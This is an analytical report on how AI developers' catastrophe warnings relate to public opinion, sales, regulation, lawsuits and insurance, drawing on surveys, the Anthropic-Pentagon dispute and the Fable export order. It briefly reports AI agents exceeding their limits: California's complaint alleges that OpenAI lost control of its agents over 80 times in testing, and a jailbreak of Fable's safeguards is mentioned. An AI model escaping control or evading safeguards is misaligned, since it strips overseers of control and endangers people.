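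Workers in the European Union seem more relaxed about AI than American workers. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 EU survey in which over 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, though 84% wanted them carefully managed. In a Pew survey of American workers that year, 36% felt hopeful about AI at work and 33% felt overwhelmed. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Trippenbach and colleagues note that workers in many European countries have stronger legal protection. Europeans could read the same warnings about extinction as Americans, so if legal protection explains the difference, opinion of AI depends a good deal on whether people expect it to harm them at work.

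### Experiments on warnings

Polls can show that fear and dislike occur together, but an experiment is needed to show that a warning causes either one.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would get people to press for AI regulation, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random.

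Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential progress hard to imagine, and can't connect a machine takeover to anything in their own lives. Internet searches for "AI extinction" had also stayed very low, even after the 2023 statement.

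The test ranked the messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked one may still have persuaded some people. It also relied on what people found compelling and didn't require them to act, for example by signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter. The test did not measure company reputation. The useful finding for developers is that talk of lost jobs is more likely to mobilize voters than talk of extinction. Amodei has warned about both, and his warning about jobs may have done developers more harm.

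*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether stories about extinction make people forget present problems. The experiments used news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did.

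This is evidence against the comparison with tobacco companies, at least for ordinary readers. A developer that talked about extinction to distract the public from deepfakes would end up with a public worried about both. But the experiments measured worry about different risks, not whether the headlines changed anyone's opinion of the companies.

Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a much longer warning in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments, and afterward the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies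 went largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Answers changed most among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% of whom raised their estimate. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

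The study had no comparison group that missed the talk, so it was not a true experiment. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the researchers. The audience was also already far more worried than average. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%. An hour of argument can probably persuade newcomers, but most of the public gets a headline or a short clip. Kestin and Soares didn't ask what the audience thought of any AI company.

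Together, these studies give good evidence that warnings can increase fear of extinction. They don't show whether that fear turns people against the companies, or whether people think better of a developer for admitting the danger.

### Trust in companies and support for restrictions

Bullock and colleagues come closest to connecting people's attitudes with what they would do to developers. They used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which took place between May and July 2023, just after the extinction statement. Three questions measured trust in AI companies, including one on whether respondents trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits. Respondents also said whether they supported slowing AI development and banning advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans.

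People who trusted the companies more were less willing to restrict them. With trust in government, trust in AI itself and personal background held constant, people whose trust in the companies was one standard deviation higher showed less support for restrictions. Their support was 0.27 standard deviations lower for a slowdown and 0.11 lower for bans. A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary from person to person.

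Support for a slowdown and bans was linked much more strongly to perceived risk than to company trust. When Bullock and colleagues included perceived risk in the calculation, one standard deviation more of it went with 0.49 more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more support for bans. The link between company trust and a slowdown shrank to −0.14, and the link with bans disappeared. Their measure of perceived risk combines four statements, one about extinction and three about harm to oneself, to Americans and to future generations.

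These are correlations, so they don't show that winning trust would protect a company from regulation. People who oppose regulation on principle may be more inclined to trust businesses, and an accident could make people both distrust developers and support a ban. If the links were causal, a warning that raised perceived risk by one unit would have to raise trust in the companies by 3.5 units to leave support for a slowdown unchanged, and no amount of extra trust would offset the added support for a ban.

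## Do warnings win a company trust and customers?

Warnings might make people trust the company that gives them more than its rivals, even if they don't make people trust AI companies in general. A company that admits its product could be disastrous seems less likely to lie about smaller things, such as how it handles customers' data. And a buyer who finds AI frightening but needs it anyway may prefer the supplier that takes the fear seriously.

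The argument that warnings build trust is different from the claim that they are good marketing. As marketing, a warning implies that AI is powerful, which can impress even people who think the speaker is exaggerating, and it may help sell every developer's products. A warning can build trust only if people think the speaker means it, and the benefit should go mainly to that speaker. The likely customers also differ. A hedge fund that wants the most powerful model might respond to the marketing, while a hospital that fears a scandal might respond to the candor.

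### What happens when sellers admit faults

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of experiments found that two-sided advertisements, which mention a product's weaknesses as well as its strengths, were more believable than one-sided ones but no more persuasive overall. Raising an objection in other kinds of messages made them slightly more persuasive if the speaker answered it and slightly less persuasive if the speaker did not. Catastrophe warnings often leave the objection unanswered. Hubinger, for example, said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

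Lawyers use a related tactic called "stealing thunder", which means disclosing bad news about your own side before someone else does. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen tested it in 2005 by telling people about a crisis at a company. Those who heard the news from the company found the company more credible than those who heard it from someone else, and they tended to think the crisis was less severe.

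These findings may not apply to AI developers. The weakness admitted in a two-sided advertisement is usually minor, and a company that discloses a crisis normally promises to end it, but a developer that warns of extinction from AI continues to build AI.

*Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) reports spoken answers recorded from 1,087 American adults in the spring. Researchers quoted Elon Musk's statement that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. A majority did not, and several brought up, without prompting, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. Many of them already had strong opinions of Musk, so they might have trusted a less famous executive more.

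### Which acts are hard to fake

Economists call an act a costly signal if it is convincing because an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating it. An essay about extinction costs almost nothing to publish, so it is weak evidence of its author's sincerity. Turning down a contract can be stronger evidence, depending on what the company expects to gain by refusing.

Suppose a reputation for caution would bring a developer $300 million in extra profit. A developer that cared only about money would give up a contract worth $200 million to get that reputation, but not one worth $500 million. Only a developer that also valued caution for its own sake would give up the larger contract.

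Delaying a finished model can also be a costly signal if the company loses sales. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic lost any by restricting Mythos, since the company still supplied the model to dozens of large organizations. A promise to slow down costs a company nothing until it slows down. Almost two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow together, so this doesn't prove he was insincere, but skeptical customers have no reason yet to think his call cost Anthropic anything.

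Customers also have to notice a sacrifice before they can reward it. In late February 2026, Anthropic dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee they were safe, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*. The pledge was one of the company's most relevant commitments to catastrophe, and keeping it could have been extremely expensive. Yet Anthropic's public standing improved that week, because people were watching its fight with the Pentagon.

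### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received contracts of the same size that year. CBS News' *What's behind the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* reported that Anthropic's model was the only one on the military's classified networks. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's technology and threatened to ban the company from all government contracts if it did not agree. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It lost the contract on February 27, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon almost immediately.

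President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

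Anthropic described the damage differently to different audiences. On March 5, Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, because the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. The company sued the following Monday. In the court filings, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales*). Hundreds of millions of dollars from Defense Department work alone were at risk.

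Both statements could be true, because Amodei was describing what the law required and Rao was estimating how customers would behave if some of them feared a much broader ban. But neither gave a neutral forecast, since Amodei wanted to keep customers calm and Rao wanted to show a judge serious harm.

The refusal was a much costlier signal than an essay. The Pentagon had threatened Anthropic in advance, so the company knew it was risking far more than $200 million. Digiday suggested that the lost contract might prove to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spending in years. But Digiday had the benefit of hindsight, since the publicity had already arrived, and a company that wanted only publicity could have found a safer way to get it.

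Anthropic was not warning of extinction, however. Its admirers may have cared about surveillance and known nothing about its views on superintelligence. If customers rewarded the refusal, that is evidence that they like visible restraint. They might care much less about a warning that requires no sacrifice from the company.

Many consumers rewarded Anthropic at first. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on Saturday, February 28, a day after the contract ended. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) described a boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's new contract. The data company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% the day after OpenAI announced the deal, while one-star reviews rose 775%, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. Without the usual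 number of uninstalls, we can't calculate from these percentages how many people joined the boycott. ChatGPT had around 900 million users worldwide.

The download estimates are also inconsistent. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT's American downloads fell 13% the day after the announcement. Similarweb, another data company, estimated that they rose almost 4% on Sunday, March 1, to about 312,000, while Claude's rose 69% to about 186,000. The two companies may have measured different days, but by Similarweb's figures, ChatGPT was still gaining more new users than Claude that Sunday. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads for the first time, which is more consistent with Apple's ranking than with Similarweb's count.

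These new users were probably worth less to Anthropic than the contract. Similarweb's estimates imply that about 76,000 more people downloaded Claude on Sunday than on Saturday. If that increase had lasted a month, and one in twenty of the extra users had paid $20 a month for a year, Anthropic would have earned about $27 million. Saturday's downloads were already high, so the true increase was larger, but three times that income would still be well below $200 million.

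The dispute seems to have hurt OpenAI's image more than it helped Anthropic's. Pulsar, a company that tracks online conversation, scored how positively people talked about each brand. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3, which accounted for about 70% of the change in the gap between them. That can still help Anthropic win customers from OpenAI, but it suggests more anger at OpenAI than growing admiration for Anthropic's caution.

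Americans generally sympathized with Anthropic once they heard about its dispute with the government. In a poll summarized by Briefly, more than half of adults thought the government had gone too far, and two-thirds said technology companies had a responsibility to set limits on their AI products. Supporters of both parties praised Anthropic's refusal when Slingshot Strategies interviewed them. But the researchers had described the refusal in their question, and most respondents knew too little about AI companies to tell them apart.

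Anthropic's losses among businesses and agencies are harder to measure. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, Fortune reported. In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contract protections. Nolan notes that a federal district court had by then largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. But a divided appeals court panel had upheld the supply chain designation, so cautious buyers still had reason to hesitate.

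Particle News reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by early June, so other customers more than made up for any who held back. A $3 billion loss or gain in sales from the dispute would be impossible to detect in that total.

### How people rate the companies

If warnings earned trust, Anthropic should have a better reputation than OpenAI and Google, and a much better one than Meta, where executives played the danger down. A prominent ranking of 100 well-known companies by reputation partly supports this, placing Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). Most other measures point the other way, including scores in Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, brand tracking by YouGov, and a CNBC poll covered in TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least*.

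| Measure in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation rank, February–March | 15th | 68th | – | – | Axios |
| Chatbot's reputation score, May | 47.4 | 58.3 | 61.2 | 51.1 | Morning Consult |
| General impression of chatbot, July | 15.2 | 22.4 | – | – | YouGov |
| Customer satisfaction, July | 62.5 | 55.0 | 56.0 | – | YouGov |
| Trust in chief executive on AI, ages 18–34, August | 24% | 31% | 26% | 29% | TechSpot |

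A dash means that the source doesn't give a figure.

Anthropic's high rank is probably due partly to who rated it. The Harris Poll, which conducted the survey, asked people to rate only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, and about 325 people rated each one. Anthropic was not yet widely known, so its raters were probably unusually interested in AI. They answered between February 13 and March 3, so some rated the company at the height of the Pentagon dispute.

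Morning Consult's low score for Claude is hard to interpret because many people barely knew the product. The survey sampled only 302 adults, and 32% had heard of Claude. Even so, people who wanted a safety-minded supplier don't seem to have recognized one. Just 23.9% thought Claude aligned well with their values, and it scored lowest of the five leading brands on nearly every question about personal attachment.

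Obscurity may also explain some of the distrust of Amodei. The pollsters asked young people whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, and those who had never heard of Amodei had little reason to say yes. But nothing in the poll suggests that warning of catastrophe helped him, since more of them trusted Mark Zuckerberg. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who has said he isn't worried about human-level AI, was the most trusted, at 35%. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, points out that a majority distrusted each of the nine.

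People can believe that a warning is sincere without trusting the company behind it. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in Politico's September poll, about half of Americans said the AI leaders issuing warnings believed them. But in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), only 9% thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they did it mainly to help themselves. When Verasight asked who was better placed to judge whether a model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, 30% trusted the US government more, and the rest didn't know enough to say. The two polls used different questions and samples, but together they suggest that believing a company's warning doesn't easily lead people to trust its other proposals.

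Amodei's view that the public distrusts companies in general would explain this. Сизов (2026), in *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*, reports that Amodei also said ordinary people always suspect they are being fooled in some new way. If he is right, many will suspect a trick in the warnings too.

Companies might gain more trust by making their products safer. In Morning Consult's survey, 44% of people said safety guardrails would increase their trust in AI, more than chose any other measure. People who want guardrails may only want a chatbot that protects private information and gives children sensible answers. The rankings and polls that compare the companies all date from before the warnings of September 2026, the loudest so far, so they can't show whether those warnings changed which company anyone prefers.

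### Frightened people still use chatbots

Fear of AI can lead customers to choose a more careful company only if it doesn't stop them from buying altogether, and it usually doesn't seem to. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The 85% figure excludes people who had never used a chatbot, some of whom may have stayed away out of fear.

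Verasight's figures are consistent with that possibility. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 34% were very concerned that AI systems might escape human control, and 20% of those who knew of any AI tool had used none in the past month. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 56% and 40%. The two age groups in between followed the same pattern. But older people tend to take up new technology more slowly, so age could explain most of this pattern. Using AI may also make it less frightening. In a survey by Anthropic, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about losing jobs to it, compared with 70% of people who never used it.

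People who fear extinction from AI have rarely acted on that fear together. On February 28, 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest yet. Similarweb estimated that roughly 110,000 Americans downloaded Claude that day. Far more people joined that weekend's boycott of ChatGPT than the march, but they were objecting to surveillance and weapons, and many seem to have switched to another chatbot instead of giving up AI.

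Most people who went off ChatGPT over the following months don't seem to have chosen Anthropic, the company known for its warnings. YouGov (2026) asked Americans who had recently used AI which tool they liked most. Between February and July, ChatGPT lost 5.9 percentage points, while Google's Gemini gained 6.8, Microsoft's Copilot 3.0 and Anthropic's Claude only 0.8. Google also had a Pentagon contract, which evidently didn't put many people off. It promoted Gemini heavily and could offer it to people who already used its other products, so convenience may have mattered more to them than a company's principles.

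### Good models or a good name?

Anthropic has done far better with businesses than with consumers. Ramp, a company that processes corporate spending, found that 56% of organizations paying for generative AI in March 2026 used Anthropic, up from 29% a year earlier. OpenAI's share was larger, at 84%, but had fallen slightly.

Most of that rise must have come before the Pentagon dispute, since the refusal was only days or weeks old when Ramp took its March figure. The consumer app was already growing too. Claude's share of the American chatbot app market rose from 1.5% in August 2025 to 4% in February 2026, and the share of users who abandoned it fell from 55% to 36%. Anthropic's leaders had already been warning of catastrophe for years, so a reputation that had changed little can't easily explain why sales suddenly took off.

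The products had changed a great deal. By February, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to Analytics Insight. That was about 18% of the company's total. YouGov also found that 7.1% of knowledge workers liked Claude most, compared with 1.9% of frontline workers. Programmers and analysts have more use than drivers and cooks do for a tool that writes code and reports, but no obvious reason to be more afraid of extinction.

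Satisfaction scores also fit this explanation. People who had only heard of Claude had a less favorable impression of it than of ChatGPT, but Claude's customers were more satisfied than ChatGPT's. If the company's good reputation were attracting buyers to an ordinary product, we would expect the reverse.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when its models lost ground to OpenAI's while its leaders kept warning about AI's dangers. The models may not have been the only reason, since Mowshowitz also mentions customers' worries about how Anthropic's Fable model retains their data, and claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. The slower rate was still 45% a quarter, which would more than quadruple sales in a year. But Anthropic's reputation for taking danger seriously did not keep growth at its earlier pace when a competitor had a better product.

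Reputation may still decide some sales, especially when two models are about equally good. A bank's compliance department might reject a supplier it considers reckless, and few outsiders would hear about it. If this happened often, large companies should be especially likely to choose Anthropic, since they have more lawyers and more to lose from a scandal. But in Ramp's data, Anthropic's share varied only between 54% and 57% across companies of different sizes, while OpenAI's rose from about 79% among the smallest to 91% among the largest. Ramp may miss some big customers that buy Claude through a cloud provider, but its data show little sign that the most cautious buyers favor the developer that warns most.

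## Does alarm reach developers through politics, courts and insurers?

Most customers who distrust a developer seem to keep buying from it, but officials and judges can stop its sales even when its customers are happy. If fear of AI ever costs developers a large part of their value, it will probably be through such restrictions. There were several cases of restriction in 2026, though in most of them people had a more immediate reason to act than fear of catastrophe.

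### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on June 9, 2026. Two days later, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about a report describing a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. On June 12, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model but failed, and that evening the Commerce Department sent the company a letter.

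Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the only way to be sure of complying was to disable both models for everyone. Fable became available again on July 1.

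Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $46 billion a year, or roughly $2.3 billion over those 18 days. Most of that was not at risk, because the older models stayed on sale and Fable had been out for only three days. If a tenth of revenue depended on the two models, and none of those customers switched to an older one, the order cost about $230 million, or 2% of a quarter's sales.

The concessions may harm Anthropic more in the long run. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Bove also thought the risk of another shutdown could hinder the company's IPO. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI need to sell their best models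 worldwide to justify their valuations. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank called the order "not great news" for American technology firms if it proved more than temporary. It proved temporary, and in November investors valued Anthropic at over 40% more than they had in May.

### Did Anthropic talk itself into the order?

Some technologists blamed the order on Anthropic's own warnings, especially those about Mythos. The Financial Times found that words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up five in every 1,000 words that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman (reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban*, 2026).

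Anthropic had done a lot to persuade officials that Mythos was in a class of its own, so it was badly placed to argue in June that a way around Fable's safeguards hardly mattered. David Sacks wrote that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

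But both those warnings and the order concerned hacking, which people can worry about without believing that AI threatens human extinction. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists the reported causes as a warning from Amazon's chief executive, fear of unauthorized Chinese access and worries about cybersecurity. A legal analysis in Lawfare likewise concluded that the government wanted to control dangerous outputs, such as help with cyberattacks.

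Speaking less about danger didn't protect OpenAI. Its leaders used the language of risk about an eighth as often as Anthropic's, yet within two weeks the administration had pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had vetted. OpenAI fared better than Anthropic in that it never had to recall a model already in use, but officials intervened before GPT-5.6's general release and only after Anthropic's model was out.

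The government complained that day that Anthropic seemed too relaxed. A source familiar with official thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. Sacks called the refusal inconsistent with Anthropic's image as a safety-first lab. A developer that warns often may therefore face a stricter standard when something goes wrong, which is a real disadvantage of warning, though it is hard to measure.

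Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon may also have contributed to the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted speculation that the government was singling the company out after that dispute. Sacks denied any connection. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). The government never published its reasons, so outsiders can't say how much each motive mattered.

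### The voluntary framework

President Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June that set up a "voluntary framework" for showing the most advanced models to the government before release. The review would last up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Just Security noted that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, which the president could not lawfully have created without a statute.

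Developers have had reason to treat it as mandatory anyway. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the June dispute told Axios. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order in effect set up a preapproval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it. From the political left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same view and reported that the administration settled the details in early August but declined to publish them.

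A delay costs a developer more if its rivals don't have to wait. Suppose a model earns its money over the six months before a better one replaces it. If the government holds up one developer's model for a month while rivals release theirs on time, that developer may lose a sixth of the model's sales. If every model arrives a month late, each still sells for six months, and the developer receives its profits a month later. At a 10% required return, that lowers the value of those profits by about 0.8%. Chinese developers don't have to wait, which is why Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the American limits could hand them a victory.

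Fear of cyberattacks clearly helped produce this system, but Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, partly blamed a lack of alarm. In remarks that PYMNTS quotes, he said that officials who had dismissed the risks had done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts, and were left with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". If he is right, the government might have given developers a more predictable process by taking the earlier warnings more seriously.

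### A proposed ban and the local votes

Senator Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence is the clearest case of fear of catastrophe threatening developers. In September, he also arranged to brief other senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to Axios. The ban is not law, so developers have lost no sales because of it. With Trump in office, it would almost certainly need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to override a veto.

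Investors could still value developers less because the ban might be enacted. If half of Anthropic's value at the IPO depended on systems the ban would cover, and investors saw a 2% chance of its becoming law, they would value the company 1%, or about $15 billion, lower. That is many times the likely cost of the June order, even though the order happened. The 2% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower while Trump is president. It could rise after 2028 if a "ban AI" movement emerges, as some AI chiefs privately fear.

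Local voters have already restricted data centers. On November 3, they voted against them in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution.

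Those complaints explain a local vote better than fear of extinction does. Moving a data center to another county can protect the local water supply, but it doesn't make residents any safer from superintelligence. Campaigners may still have won some votes from people who simply distrust AI.

A lost vote first hurts the company planning the building, which might be a supplier or a developer, such as Google or Meta, that builds for itself. Anthropic buys its computing from others, so it would be affected later, through higher prices or slower delivery. It has committed to about $750 billion of computing, so if scarcer sites raised the cost of that capacity by 1%, the increase would be $7.5 billion. Some of its contracts may fix the price, and builders can look for more receptive towns, so the near-term cost is probably smaller.

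### A lawsuit over the slowdown

The September call for a slowdown led to a lawsuit against developers within a week. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on September 18 on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the company chiefs' public agreement on a slower pace was an illegal deal between competitors that would make subscriptions less valuable.

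American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. If a slowdown made a $240 annual subscription worth 5% less, each subscriber would lose $12 and could claim $36, so ten million subscribers could claim $360 million. The plaintiffs would first have to show that the companies agreed to slow down and that the agreement left subscribers worse off. The harm to subscribers looks difficult to show while developers keep releasing stronger models.

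Fear of AI lies behind both sides of this case. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs object to developers settling the matter among themselves, but not to their asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Public warnings of catastrophe would not by themselves give these plaintiffs a case.

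Amodei had foreseen the problem, and in his essay he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would grant one. The plaintiffs may well quote Amodei to show that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman to show that they went ahead. If the courts agree with the plaintiffs, developers will find it harder to slow down together, and suppliers will have less reason to fear a joint slowdown.

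### Warnings as evidence

Two states have used OpenAI's warnings against it in court. Florida sued the company and Altman on June 1, 2026, over ChatGPT's alleged part in shootings, suicides and children's dependence on chatbots (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*.

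Florida's lawyers argue that Altman knew of the danger. They quote his 2015 remark about great companies and the end of the world, his blog post from that year about a machine that wipes people out while pursuing another goal, and his admission that he keeps guns, gold and gas masks in case AI attacks.

These quotations make Altman look callous, but they don't closely match the alleged injuries. He was imagining a superhuman machine, while the state is suing over a chatbot that allegedly encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves. Florida has more relevant evidence in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. A specific warning about a product on sale is much more useful to a plaintiff than a general warning about catastrophe.

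A developer's safety promises can damage it as much as its warnings. OpenAI announced a team to work on preventing human extinction and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power. Florida alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines. A developer that had never mentioned extinction would not have made such a pledge.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it had suitable safeguards.

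Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction, because he wants the court to see an ordinary company that ran a dangerous test carelessly. But a few pages later, he quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quotation helps him argue that the danger is urgent, though his case doesn't depend on it. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

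This suit arose from an accident, so Bonta would have had a case even if OpenAI had never warned about cyberattacks. The warnings made it easier for him to argue that the company should have expected the attack. Silence might not have helped much, since lawyers can demand internal documents, and a company that discussed a danger privately while keeping it from the public would look worse. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. His complaint may be fair, but it also suggests that the danger was well known.

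The risk disclosures in Anthropic's S-1 give it a defense against shareholders who say it hid the danger. But if one of its models injured someone, that person's lawyer could quote the same disclosures to show that the company knew of the danger.

So far, these suits have brought OpenAI legal fees and bad publicity. An order to change how it trains and tests models could cost the company far more than a fine by delaying products. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a private suit that asks for OpenAI's products to be paused in Hawaii until the company adopts safety measures. That suit relies partly on public statements by former safety researchers, so insiders' warnings can supply evidence even when the company says nothing. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice, and those complaints would exist even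 without public alarm about AI catastrophe.

### What insurers leave out

Insurers had begun to withdraw from much smaller AI risks before Anthropic told shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude losses involving AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

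The losses behind these requests had ordinary causes, such as false statements by chatbots and fraud with cloned voices and faces. Insurers can pay for a very large loss at one customer. They are much more worried about a disaster well short of human extinction, in which a single faulty model causes thousands of losses at once. Insurers rely on their customers not all having losses at the same time.

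Losing insurance harms a developer mainly by exposing it to a bad year that could bankrupt it or force it to raise money on poor terms. The developer has to cover its own losses, but it no longer pays premiums, which would be at least as large on average. For example, if there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $20 billion, the average yearly loss is $200 million, and an insurer would charge at least that much to cover it.

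Exclusions could also reduce developers' sales. A hospital whose own policy no longer covers mistakes by AI might delay buying an AI system, or ask the developer to cover any losses. Large developers can afford to cover such losses more easily than small ones, so they could even gain customers because of the exclusions.

### Who gains from rules?

Regulation can favor large companies in the same way. If a safety law cost every developer $500 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 1% of its recent annualized revenue on compliance, while a startup with $1 billion in revenue would spend half of it.

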